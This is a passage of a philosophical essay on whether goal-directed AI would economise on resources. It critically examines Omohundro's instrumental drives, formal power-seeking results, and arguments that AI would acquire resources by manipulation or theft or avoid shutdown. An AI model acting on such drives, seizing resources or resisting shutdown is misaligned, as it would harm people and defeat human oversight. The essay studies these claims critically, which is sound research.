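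The formula treats an hour spent now as equal to an hour saved later. If the two have different shadow prices, the condition becomes

λ(later) × *sN* > λ(now) × *K*

Suppose the machine has urgent work, so that an hour now is worth three times as much as an hour later. It then needs 75 tasks instead of 25 to break even on the improvement. If it will have more computing than it can use from next week on, the improvement is never worth making. If the processor is idle tonight and busy tomorrow, almost any improvement is worth making. Omohundro's point that early improvements bring the most benefit still holds, but a machine in a hurry may also give up the most by making them early.

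A machine usually has to look for an improvement before it can install one, and the search may fail. If 50 hours of searching have a one-in-four chance of producing the two-hour saving, the expected saving is half an hour per task, and the search is worth starting only if more than a hundred tasks remain.

Even a very capable machine should therefore tolerate some known waste. Suppose it has eighty tasks left and has found two possible rewrites, each of which would take 50 hours. One saves two hours per task, or 160 hours in all, so the machine makes it. The other saves half an hour per task, or 40 hours in all, so the machine skips it and wastes half an hour on every remaining task. Omohundro expects that autonomous systems will ultimately want to redesign themselves completely to make better use of their resources. This is plausible for a machine with a very long working life and endless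 uses for what it saves, since *N* is then enormous, but much less plausible for one started up for an afternoon's work.

The same arithmetic bears on an objection drawn from human behaviour. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh split Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that AIs of a generic design could develop the drives, and a strong claim, that they very likely would. They think Omohundro has nearly established the weak claim. They question the strong claim because people, who are also intelligent and have goals, often do little to improve themselves. Many reject high-powered careers, and some sacrifice cognitive ability for other pleasures.

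One commenter replied that humans face constraints that hardly any AI would face, such as a short productive life and the high opportunity cost of learning. The commenter had read that lifetime income peaks with a master's degree because a doctorate takes too long. This is a good defence of Omohundro, but it explains the missing self-improvement by a large *K* and a small *N*. Whether an agent improves itself would then depend on its circumstances as well as on having goals.

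### Taking more or using less

When a resource has a positive shadow price, a machine gains as much from saving a unit as from acquiring another. Efficiency and acquisition are both responses to the same shortage, though Omohundro treats them as separate drives. He expects machines to acquire resources by trade, manipulation or theft, and to do so quickly, before others claim them. The machine should use whichever response sets back its goal less, and if that is acquisition, wasting the resource can be rational.

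Suppose a delivery robot uses two kilowatt-hours more than it needs to on each round. It could eliminate this waste by spending fifty hours improving its motor-control program. It can also get more electricity from a charging point, which takes one minute per kilowatt-hour. Improving the program would save two minutes of charging per round, so the robot would need 1,500 rounds to make up the fifty hours. If it has only a hundred rounds left, it will achieve its goal better by continuing to waste electricity.

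Cheap electricity has this effect because the cure would take hours of the robot's time and save electricity. If the cure used and saved the same resource, a cheaper supply would lower the value of what it used and what it saved by the same factor, and the cure would still break even after the same number of rounds. Abundance of one resource therefore encourages waste of that resource mainly when something else is scarce, as time is here.

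Omohundro's predictions that an AI will acquire resources and use them efficiently can conflict. The easier it is for the chess robot to break into other computers, the less it gains from spending time before a match on careful programming. An observer who sees a machine wasting energy or computing power cannot conclude that it has no goal or is incompetent, because it may have found a supply that is easy to get.

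### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) try to state Omohundro's thesis mathematically. Their model universe has a finite number of regions, each in some state. At each step, the agent assigns resources to the regions, keeps any it doesn't assign for the next step, and chooses one action in each region. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions are available there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region, and each term depends only on that region's final state. The agent follows the best strategy available.

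The results concern regions to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that their final state doesn't affect its utility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in such a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces new resources without permanently using any up. Their example is building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy and later returns it. The formal definition is stricter than the example, since every step must return all the resources it used. A "free lunch" needs no resources at all.

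Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent can carry out a cheap lunch alongside an optimal strategy, using only resources that the strategy leaves idle in the other regions, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region. This result is weak because another optimal strategy may leave the region alone. To show that every optimal strategy takes resources from the region, they add the premise that those resources make possible a plan for the other regions that beats the best plan the agent could carry out without them. The stronger result also holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

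The further premise amounts to assuming scarcity. If the agent can already do as well as possible in the other regions, no plan can beat its best plan there, so the argument fails.

In the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it is indifferent to, assuming there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as there are bits in that region. This assumption ensures that the agent has a use for practically all the energy the region can supply.

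Suppose instead that the region holds ten bits and there are only three 0s elsewhere. The agent burns three bits to turn the three 0s into 1s, after which it can do no better. It may burn the other seven, but gains nothing by doing so.

With the same ten units of energy available and three needed, the agent could flip a finished bit to 0 and back three times, wasting six units, and still end with a perfect score. Nothing in the model rules this out, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify which of several optimal strategies their agent chooses. If there are twelve 0s elsewhere, each of these detours uses two units that the agent could have used to create more 1s, so no optimal strategy includes one. The theorems are only about getting resources, but the model has the same implication as the shadow price for saving them, which is that the agent has to avoid waste only when energy is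 short.

In this model, resources can only widen the agent's choices, so a surplus is never a burden to store, guard or think about. The agent also finds the best strategy without doing any computing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this makes it more or less omniscient, and that their results may have little bearing on what a practical algorithm would find. Because the agent does no computing, it cannot gain from a faster search program, so Omohundro's main example of an efficiency improvement does not apply in the model.

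Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that such specific rules about regions and resources can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, summarises the outcome as a trade-off in which the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain any region if it can get more utility from the resources elsewhere. He thinks this adds little to familiar discussions of trade-offs. That seems fair as a comment on the mathematics, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves say that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who finds Omohundro's argument obvious. But the model is useful for showing which premises the argument needs.

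The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and that living matter holds roughly another 10⁸ joules per square metre. They argue that larger supplies elsewhere would not protect the Earth unless stripping it took more resources than it yielded. This is correct for an agent whose shadow price for energy stays well above zero however much it has, but Tipler could be right about an agent with a goal like the capped one above.

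### From "would help" to "will do"

The argument so far shows when a saving would help an agent, but the philosopher Gallow warns in *Instrumental Divergence* against predicting behaviour from this. He writes that being a billionaire would help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. His other example is an agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its mind, develop new technology or hoard resources would only delay the milk.

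Both examples fit the investment condition. The would-be billionaire faces a large *K* and a low chance of success. The milk carrier makes only one trip (*N* = 1), so an improvement to its route-planning that takes ten minutes is worth making only if it saves more than ten minutes on that trip. Omohundro's argument is compatible with Gallow's warning as long as its defenders state the drawbacks as well as the benefits. Such arguments also need an account of what it is to promote a goal, as Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. In the calculations above, a saving promotes the goal if it raises the highest total the machine can reach.

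Gallow also has a more radical argument, which assumes we know nothing about the goal. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia may care about anything, including how it gets things done. Gallow assumes that every possible world has the same chance of satisfying Sia, and that learning how much Sia likes one world gives no information about the others. From these assumptions, he proves that in a one-off choice between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

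This also applies to frugal and wasteful plans. A world in which the robot delivers the parcels using 4 kWh differs from one in which it uses 5, and an agent with random desires would prefer the wasteful world half the time.

In more complicated choices, Gallow finds three biases. Sia tends to preserve its desires, to leave less to chance, and to give itself more choices later. He finds no general bias towards gathering resources, developing technology or improving one's own mind. The preference for leaving less to chance may even make an agent slightly less inclined to improve itself, since it cannot easily foresee what it will do after an upgrade. Such biases need not be large. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of choosing each of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

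The bias towards later choices makes an agent with random desires more likely than not to save a resource, but only where the saved units give it further options. Imagine a robot with two routes to a depot. The wasteful route uses up its fuel, so it has to stay at the depot. The frugal route leaves enough fuel to go on to any of four other places, or to stay. Five of the six possible outcomes therefore require the frugal route. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one the robot likes best, there is a 5/6 chance that it takes the frugal route. If the leftover fuel is not enough to get anywhere, each route has only one outcome, and the chance falls to 1/2.

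The exact odds deserve little trust because they depend on how we count outcomes. Thorstad (2026) illustrates this problem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticising an argument by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, because being switched off is a single state that leads nowhere else. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine can do things like count sheep. By the same method of counting, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland and never come back, although nothing important about being out of action has changed. Likewise, if the depot has fifty parking bays and we count each as a separate outcome, the frugal route leads to 54 outcomes and the wasteful one to 50, so the chance of choosing the frugal route drops from 83% to about 52%.

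Random desires are also somewhat artificial. A delivery company has no reason to build a robot that is as likely to enjoy burning fuel as to dislike it. If the robot cares only about where the parcels end up, spare fuel matters to it only insofar as it affects later deliveries. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar assumption, since their agent cares only about final states. Gallow instead considers random desires, and much of the disagreement between them comes from this difference. His result shows that intelligence and instrumental rationality alone do not make an agent thrifty, but machines built to produce particular results may still avoid waste.

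### Enlarging what an agent can do

Tarsney's approach lies between the two. He also draws the agent's goals at random, but he asks which situations the agent would choose to be in. He defines an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is an assignment of probabilities to final outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the situation also makes the agent slightly more likely to get whatever it wants, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even give something up or take some risk to get there.

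Tarsney mentions money, energy and computing power as resources that might expand an agent's options in every direction, though he concedes that this takes "quite a bit of idealization". He writes about acquiring them, but an efficiency improvement that uses up no resources has the same effect. A machine that learns to do each job with half the energy can still do everything it could before, and it can use the energy it saves for something else, or waste it if that is its goal.

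Few improvements come without a tradeoff, however, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all situations in a way that predicts the choices of agents with unknown goals. In a version of his example with four outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the rest equally good should rule out the terrible one. An agent that finds one outcome good and the rest worthless should raise the chance of the good one to 1/2, since ruling out another outcome would raise it only to 1/3. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal therefore cannot predict which ability it will choose.

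Most efficiency improvements make some plans possible and others impossible, as when a program runs faster but needs more memory. Tarsney's positive results support the prediction that a capable machine will abandon a dominated plan when the resources it saves would extend what it can do. They don't support any prediction about which point on the efficient frontier it will choose.

### Other things the agent cares about

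In the 2026 paper, Thorstad splits Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is about what would help agents reach their goals, and Goal Pursuit is about what they are likely to pursue. He doubts that Goal Realization implies Goal Pursuit, because agents have several goals at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the welfare of others and the rule of law.

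This objection is weaker when applied to efficiency. Seizing power or robbing a bank usually harms other people, so an agent that cares about them has a strong reason to refrain. A machine that rewrites its own search program to run in half the time need not take anything from anyone. The main downsides are the time it spends and the risk of breaking a working program, and the investment condition already includes both. A machine that meets the condition has a reason to improve its program, and its other values will often have no bearing on the choice.

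An AI's other goals can sometimes count against saving a scarce resource. A delivery robot could save ten minutes by driving through a playground, or save energy by dimming the lights that make it visible to cyclists. If its goals include keeping the children and cyclists safe, it will give up these savings, and someone who measures only time and energy will call it inefficient.

Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing something at all from pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Arguments that AI threatens humanity require machines to want power strongly enough to sacrifice almost everything else for it, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish this. Efficiency has a stopping point, because a machine gains nothing from a further improvement that uses more resources than it will save. When the machine reaches that point depends on how many tasks remain and how much the saved resources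 can still contribute to the goal.

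## Whether being rational or intelligent already requires efficiency

Every reason to economise so far has depended on a shortage, because saving time or energy helps a machine only if it has a use for what it saves. But some philosophers hold that a rational agent uses as little as possible to achieve its ends, and some computer scientists include economy in their definition of intelligence. Psychologists have also found that even infants expect an agent to take the short route to its goal. If a strong enough version of any of these ideas is true, a goal-directed AI would have to be efficient even when it had no shortage of anything.

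### Effective means and necessary means

The philosopher John Rawls (1999) gives a standard statement of the view that rationality requires efficiency in *A Theory of Justice*. He lists a few principles of rational choice that he considers beyond dispute, at least for short-term plans such as a holiday. The first is the principle of effective means. An agent that wants a particular result should achieve it "with the least expenditure of means (whatever they are)". If the means are fixed, the agent should achieve as much of the result as they allow.

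Rawls presents the rule about fixed means and the rule of least expenditure as two versions of one principle, but they have different implications when an agent has more than it needs. Suppose the chess robot with 64 gigabytes of memory replaces its 8-gigabyte program with one that plays equally well but uses 40. The robot still plays the best chess its memory allows, so it satisfies the rule about fixed means. But it breaks the rule of least expenditure by using more memory than it needs, even though it wins as many games as before. So only the rule of least expenditure could show that a rational agent economises on things it has plenty of.

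Rawls applies the principle only where the alternatives are "in other respects neutral", and he admits that they often are not. Of the three delivery plans, the principle rules out plan C, which takes more time and more energy than plan B. It does not settle the choice between plan B and plan A, which is faster but uses more energy. Rawls thinks that in such cases the agent has to judge how much it wants each thing.

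Rawls's remarks on daily routines also rely on scarcity. People tie their shoelaces simply, he writes, because their time is limited and they have other things to do. A prisoner in a cell might take his time and invent elaborate ways of doing the same routines. Rawls does not call the prisoner irrational. He believes that people enjoy exercising complex skills for their own sake, so the prisoner gets an enjoyment from the ritual that a quick knot would not give him.

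Many philosophers who write about means and ends defend a more modest requirement. An agent that intends an end and believes some step is necessary for it must either take that step or give up the end. A robot that intends to deliver a hundred parcels has to load them. Plans A, B and C all include loading, so this requirement does not rule out any of them, even though plan C is wasteful.

Under the requirement to take necessary means, an agent must sometimes economize. If the robot's battery holds only 4 kWh, it cannot carry out plan A, which needs 10, or plan C, which needs 5. Plan B is then the only one of the three that delivers the parcels, so using less energy is a necessary means to delivering them. With 5 kWh, the robot may again choose plan C without violating the requirement.

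### One end and more than enough

The philosopher Adrian Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the structure of the self*, starts from the common-sense idea that an agent acts rationally if it achieves a given end using the fewest resources. The usual reasons for accepting this are that resources are limited and that people have other ends. Piper argues that the agent would have a reason to economise even if neither were true.

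Piper imagines a man whose only end is to make money and who has more than enough resources for it. He may still have to reach several intermediate ends first, such as finding premises and hiring staff. If he squanders resources on one part of the plan, he may be unable to carry out another. Piper writes that "more than sufficient resources are not the same as infinite resources", so he has to weigh what he spends on each part against what he leaves for the others. She thanks the philosopher Ned McClennen for this version of the argument.

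The argument shows only that the man has a reason to avoid waste that could leave him short of what his plan needs. Suppose the whole plan, including every intermediate end, needs 60 units of some resource and he has 100. He has a reason not to waste more than 40, but no such reason to avoid wasting 10. If he is unsure how much the plan will need, he should keep a reserve because he might still run short.

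The example also makes the argument more convincing. A man who wants as much money as possible can never have enough, so every coin he wastes leaves him with less of what he wants. The argument is less convincing for a man who wants to fill one bathtub and lives beside a lake, because he can waste water and still fill the tub.

Piper adds that efficiency in this sense is roughly interchangeable with maximising utility. Elsewhere in the book, she describes the ideal as minimising the ratio of resources spent to ends achieved. But an agent that minimises this ratio can behave very differently from one that maximises its results. Suppose one of the hundred parcels is for the house next to the depot, and the robot can deliver it with 0.01 kWh, while the full round under plan B uses 0.04 kWh per parcel. A robot that minimised only the ratio would deliver that one parcel and stop, because delivering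 all hundred would raise the ratio.

A goal-directed system whose only aim is efficiency would therefore do little work. It also needs a goal that determines how much to do, and efficiency can then help it choose how to do it.

### Reginald, who would rather not rehearse

Piper also argues that rationality does not require even this secondary kind of efficiency. She distinguishes object-ends, which are what an agent wants to achieve, from meta-ends, which are how it wants to achieve them. In her example, Gladys wants an education. Gladys pursues it efficiently by going to college, and keeps her integrity by choosing a college with a socially progressive reputation. Efficiency and integrity are both meta-ends, as are honesty, grace and good taste. An agent can want any of them for its own sake or because it helps with something else.

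Piper also proposes that an agent has a particular end, at least minimally, if discovering that its action hinders that end would move it to stop, other things being equal. The agent need not have thought about the end beforehand. Piper considers it an open question whether discovering that an action is inefficient would move someone to stop.

The test suits machines well because it concerns what they would do. The chess robot is short of time but has memory to spare, so by this test it intends to be efficient with time but not with memory. An observer could remove the time limit to find out whether the robot saves time for its own sake. If it saved time only to find better moves, it would then stop hurrying.

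Piper concludes that efficiency is "one contingent value among others". She considers the obvious objection that people can pursue any meta-end more or less fully. Someone who prefers honesty to efficiency still tries to be as honest as possible, and so seems to be efficient at being honest. On this view, all rational action maximises something, so efficiency has a special status after all.

She answers with a story about Reginald, a mole in a local government office whose assignment is to obstruct its work. He decides to flood the office with useless paperwork. He could print the forms himself and hope that his staff will use them, but it is more efficient to convince his superiors that the forms are useful. To convince them, he needs to argue eloquently, and he knows that without rehearsal he will forget some of his arguments and deliver the rest with less polish. But he finds rehearsing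 too boring, so he decides to rely on his wits.

Reginald cares more about excitement than efficiency when the two conflict, and he is unwilling to give up his personal style even for a long-term aim. Piper sees nothing irrational in these preferences.

An efficiency expert might reply that Reginald avoids boredom efficiently, since he does it by relying on his wits. Piper asks how he efficiently achieves the end of relying on his wits, and the expert can only answer that he does so by relying on them. In her view, this answer confuses causing an end with being that end. Rehearsal causes eloquence, and an hour of it can produce more or less eloquence, but relying on one's wits does not cause itself. If it counts as an efficient means to itself, so does every action.

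If every action must count as efficient, then it is true but empty to say that rational agents are efficient. But if some actions can be inefficient, then efficiency is a particular way of acting, which an agent may rank below others, as Reginald does. As Piper puts it, the principle of maximising utility is consistent only if it is either vacuous or limited in scope.

### Adding boredom to the calculation

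A utility theorist has a better reply than the efficiency expert does, which is that Reginald has several ends and a rational agent should weigh all of them together. Piper illustrates this with Myrtle, who wants a simple life as well as an efficient one. For her, simplicity includes weaving her own cloth, chopping firewood and collecting rainwater in a bucket on the fire escape. She has to decide how much time and energy she will give to these things before she would rather just get them done. On this view, efficiency is one end alongside simplicity, and rationality requires her to find the best balance between them.

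We can use numbers to do the same for Reginald. Suppose he has an 80% chance of convincing his superiors if he rehearses and a 60% chance if he does not. Convincing them gives him a utility of 10, and the boredom of an evening's rehearsal reduces his utility by 3. Rehearsing has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5, and improvising has 0.6 × 10 = 6. He should improvise, so he acts as a rational economic agent after all.

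Piper suspects that this makes the theory empty again, because a theorist can always add a taste that fits what the agent did. Her example is Sylvester, who must choose between dentistry and poetry. He concludes that he would be happier overall as a rich dentist, but then finds himself writing poems, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his patients. He regrets in advance the money he will not make. If the theorist answers that Sylvester must have wanted poetry more all along, no behaviour could break the rule. Piper thinks some ends remain compelling even after an agent has ranked them lower, and that Sylvester may rationally follow one.

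The charge of emptiness is fair if a theorist works out the utilities after seeing the choice, but weaker if the theorist fixes them beforehand. Reginald's numbers let us predict what he would do if convincing his superiors were worth 20 instead of 10. Rehearsing would then give 0.8 × 20 − 3 = 13 and improvising 12, so he should rehearse. If he still improvises, either the numbers were wrong or he is not maximising expected utility. Piper herself says that her criticism mostly concerns how widely the theory applies and does not bear on the theory's validity in the economics of free markets.

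But this defence gives up the claim about efficiency. It lets us predict that Reginald will respond to higher stakes, but not that he will prepare his arguments well or save time, energy or anything else an outsider can measure. A robot whose utility function rewarded detours could be perfectly rational and drive twice as far as necessary. Piper makes a related point about moral choices, using the question of whether it would cost less to give money away or to hand out leaflets. People who ask this ordinarily mean which would cost them less given their other ends, and she doubts that "least costly" has a clear meaning apart from anyone's ends.

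Piper also argues against treating the maximising of utility as an end above all others. A theorist cannot justify this end by saying that it maximises utility, because that assumes the point in question. The agent also cannot rank it first by weighing advantages and disadvantages, because a genuine comparison must leave open that another end ranks higher. She therefore calls it inconsistent as an absolute final end. Utility theorists could answer that expected utility summarises an agent's preferences and is not one of the things the agent wants. That answer seems right, and it also removes any reason to expect a rational machine to have efficiency as a final goal.

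### What definitions of intelligence charge for

Rationality may permit waste that intelligence rules out. Whether it does depends on the definition, and the best-known formal definition ignores the use of computing power altogether. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed in 2007 that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They write the intelligence of an agent π as

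Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ and is at most 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Simpler environments get more weight. For example, an environment with a ten-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an eleven-bit program gets half that.

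The agent and the environment take turns. The agent receives an observation and a reward, then chooses an action. The environment doesn't change while the agent is choosing, so the agent loses no reward by thinking longer. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score under this definition. An agent that made the same choices with very little computation would have the same score.

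The formula does reward one kind of efficiency, which is learning in fewer attempts. An agent that needs a thousand attempts to learn which lever gives a reward loses what it could have earned in the meantime, so it scores lower than an agent that needs only a few. The hours each agent spends computing don't affect its score.

Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has worked on general-purpose reasoning systems since the 1990s, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that the system has a fixed, finite capacity, and that new tasks with time limits can arrive at any moment and may involve things the system has never encountered. Under his definition, a program that assumes it has time to try every possibility is not intelligent, even if it always succeeds.

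In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, relative to the knowledge its designers gave it, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. If two programs reach the same level at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet mentions efficiency in computing, time and energy as possible additions, but leaves them out of his formula.

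An intelligent machine must therefore use data efficiently under Chollet's definition and several resources efficiently under Wang's, but it need not use any computing resource efficiently under Legg and Hutter's. Choosing one of these definitions does not tell us how any machine will behave, and neither does choosing Omohundro's, which defines intelligence as solving problems with limited resources.

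Wang's definition does, however, reflect a physical limit on what machines can compute. Hutter also described a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length *l* and lets each run for a limited number of steps before every action. The number of programs doubles with every extra bit. For *l* = 200 bits, or 25 bytes, which is far shorter than useful programs, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ of them. If the machine erased just one bit for each program, using the minimum energy Landauer's principle allows at room temperature, it would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 380,000 years.

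Any machine that people can build must therefore solve hard problems without trying every possibility. This is a good reason to expect real AI systems to search efficiently, however we define intelligence, because computing power is extremely scarce relative to the number of possibilities. This scarcity constrains how designers build the machine, but the machine can search efficiently without having any goal of doing so.

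### When another minute of thought is worth it

A machine that cannot consider everything needs some way to decide when to stop thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, computer scientists then at Berkeley, gave a formal answer in 1991. They treat a computation as an action with benefits and costs. Its benefit is that it may change what the machine does next. If *c* is a computation, its value is

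VOC(*c*) = E[*U*(action chosen after *c*)] − *U*(action chosen now) − cost(*c*)

Suppose the chess robot has found a move that gives it a 60% chance of winning. Another minute of search has a one-in-five chance of finding a move that gives it a 70% chance. The expected benefit of searching is 0.2 × 10, or two percentage points. The robot should keep searching if having one less minute later in the game would lower its chance of winning by one point, but it should play the move it has if the loss would be three points.

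With no clock, the formula has no penalty for further search, so the robot should keep searching as long as there is any chance of finding a better move. Even an hour of computing is worthwhile for a gain of a hundredth of a percentage point. A machine that follows the formula perfectly will therefore limit its computing only when time is short.

In practice the machine has to estimate these values. A simple way is to look only one computation ahead, but this can go wrong. Suppose a line of play takes two minutes to check and the first minute reveals nothing. A machine that considers only the next minute will never start checking that line, because one minute of work would not change its move.

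In 1995, Russell and another computer scientist, Devika Subramanian, applied the question to whole programs instead of single computations. Lieder and Griffiths explain in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020) that a program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program it could run would perform better. The comparison includes whatever a program loses by computing for too long, because the world changes in the meantime.

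Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter arrives every ten seconds, and the designer has two programs for reading addresses. The quick one takes two seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the thorough one takes eight seconds and is right 98% of the time. The thorough program is better. If the machine and its aim stay the same but letters arrive every five seconds, the thorough program misses at least every other letter, and the quick program is better.

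Suppose a third program also gets 98% of addresses right but takes nine and a half seconds. When letters arrive every ten seconds, this program is as good as the eight-second one, and both are bounded-optimal. The slower program wastes a second and a half on each letter, but the machine has no other use for that time. So even a standard designed for limited machines allows waste when the limit does not bind.

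Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use bounded optimality to explain human thought. They note that people systematically break the laws of logic and probability, and that psychologists often explain this by saying human rationality is bounded. Lieder and Griffiths find this too vague, because infinitely many ways of thinking fit the description. In their approach, resource-rational analysis, the researcher specifies the mind's limits and works out the best way of thinking within them. A shortcut that looks like an error may be the best use of limited time.

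Lieder and Griffiths treat the limits as fixed, though they say the researcher may have to redo the analysis if exhaustion or brain growth changes them enough. The analysis describes what is efficient for one kind of mind under one set of limits. Researchers often expect people to come close to this because they also assume that evolution and learning have adapted the mind to its surroundings. A machine with a different history may not be adapted in this way, so it need not come close.

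### Deciding how long to decide

Rawls describes the same trade-off without the mathematics. He writes that deliberation is an activity like any other, and that people should continue it up to the point where the likely improvement in their plan is just worth the time and effort. He sees nothing irrational in disliking deliberation, as long as the person accepts the consequences. But a person is irrational if his refusal to think leads to misfortunes that he would later agree he should have taken the trouble to avoid. By this standard, if Reginald's speech fails, his decision not to rehearse was rational if he accepts the failure, but may not have been if he wishes he had rehearsed.

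The rule is hard to apply because an agent has to work out when to stop. Suppose someone planning a holiday could spend three hours comparing hotels, and she thinks for ten minutes about whether that would be worthwhile. Thinking about it also takes time and effort, so she should first have considered whether those ten minutes were worthwhile, and so on. If she had to justify every stage of thinking by an earlier one, she would never reach a decision.

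Any agent, human or machine, must at some point act without first calculating whether to calculate. Rationality cannot require an agent to weigh every use of every resource beforehand, because no agent could do so. Russell and Wefald's method handles this by using estimates that take so little computation that the machine can make them without first calculating whether they are worth making.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress in another way, by judging the program by its results, so the program does not have to prove that it is the best. Lieder and Griffiths stress that a machine can always meet this standard, because the standard is the best the machine can do. A machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must do at least as well as all the others.

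Something still has to find that program, whether evolution over many generations or a designer with great effort. That work happens outside the machine, whose own calculations need not include efficiency. The quick mail sorter reads an address in two seconds because someone wrote it that way. It has no subgoal of saving time, and if letters arrived more slowly, it would still take two seconds on each and make the same mistakes. So a machine can be efficient without seeking efficiency, and an observer who sees only that it is fast can't tell whether it seeks efficiency.

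### Reading goals from short paths

The remaining argument concerns how people recognise goals. In 1995 the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra, with colleagues, studied this in twelve-month-old infants. They showed the infants an animated film repeatedly until the infants lost interest. One group saw a small circle approach a large circle and jump over a rectangular barrier to reach it. A second group saw the same jump, but the rectangle stood to one side and blocked nothing.

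The researchers then removed the rectangle and showed both groups two new films. In one, the small circle still jumped, though nothing was in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. Those who had seen the circle jump over the rectangle looked longer at the jump, even though they already knew that movement. The other group showed no such difference.

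Gergely and Csibra concluded that infants interpret an action as directed at a goal when it is an efficient way to reach that goal under the circumstances. In a later experiment, a screen hid part of the scene, so the infants saw only the jump. They looked longer if removing the screen revealed nothing to jump over. Like the LessWrong essay on Alchian, the infants seem to have explained apparent waste by an unseen constraint.

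Other psychologists, including Julian Jara-Ettinger and Joshua Tenenbaum, have developed this into what they call the naive utility calculus, the proposal that people explain each other's behaviour by assuming that everyone chooses the action with the largest reward minus cost. Suppose a character will jump a low wall but not a medium one to reach a red figure, and a medium wall but not a high one to reach a blue figure. If the jumps take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, red must be worth between 1 and 2 to it, and blue between 2 and 3. When both are equally easy to reach, it should choose blue. In 2017 Shari Liu and colleagues showed films of this kind to ten-month-olds, who looked longer when the character chose the figure for which it had made less effort.

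These inferences require the observer to know which actions the character would rather avoid. If it enjoys high jumps, its willingness to jump the medium wall reveals little about how much it values the blue figure. Someone who watched Reginald improvise might likewise conclude that he cared little about the paperwork, when he just hated rehearsing.

Many things behave economically without having a goal, although some people draw the stronger conclusion from such findings that economical action is part of having one. Light passing from air into water bends and so follows the quickest route between two points, and a soap film on a wire loop settles into the shape with the smallest area. Physicists can explain both without referring to goals.

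Not every goal-directed system takes the economical route. A small circle that jumped with no obstacle in its way, but always ended up beside the large one wherever the two started, would pass Armstrong's rough test for having a goal. Economy is strong evidence of a goal because aimless movement rarely produces it. Suppose a system with the goal of reaching some place gets there directly 60% of the time, gets there by a roundabout route 30% of the time, and otherwise fails. Suppose the figures for an aimless system are 2%, 8% and 90%. A direct arrival is then 30 times as likely if the system has the goal. A roundabout arrival is weaker evidence, but it is still almost four times as likely if the system has the goal. Five separate roundabout arrivals would raise the odds in favour of the goal by a factor of about 740.

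*Goal-directedness*, an essay from a research project on what it means for an AI to have a goal, argues against tying goals to competence. A wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and drowns has presumably failed to get what it wanted. Yet if we attributed to it whichever goal best predicted its path, we would choose "wants to be in the trap" over "wants sugar". By the same method, a chess player who usually loses to a stronger opponent might seem to be trying to lose.

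The essay's remedy is to explain behaviour by both the agent's goal and its limits, such as how far it can search, what it can observe and which false beliefs it holds. Suppose an animal gains 2 units from eating a sweet berry and loses 100 from eating a poisonous one. If it cannot tell them apart and more than one berry in fifty is poisonous, its best choice is to eat none. An observer who can tell them apart will see it pass up sweet berries and may think it wasteful or uninterested in eating.

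*Goal-directedness* counts the complexity of the supposed limits against the explanation, which discourages observers from inventing limits to suit the behaviour. Measuring the limits separately is safer still. For example, an engineer can find out before a game how many positions a chess program can examine per move. If the program then loses because it overlooked a threat it couldn't have found within that limit, we can still say that it was trying to win, whether or not it used more electricity than it needed to.

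## Goals that can be finished

An efficiency improvement helps only while there is work left to do. Omohundro's chess robot never runs out of work, because it can always win another game, but many tasks people give machines end. An agent that finishes its work might then give up abilities it no longer needs, as the sea squirt does. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom mentions the animal to illustrate that an agent may prefer less intelligence when maintaining intelligence takes a lot of resources.

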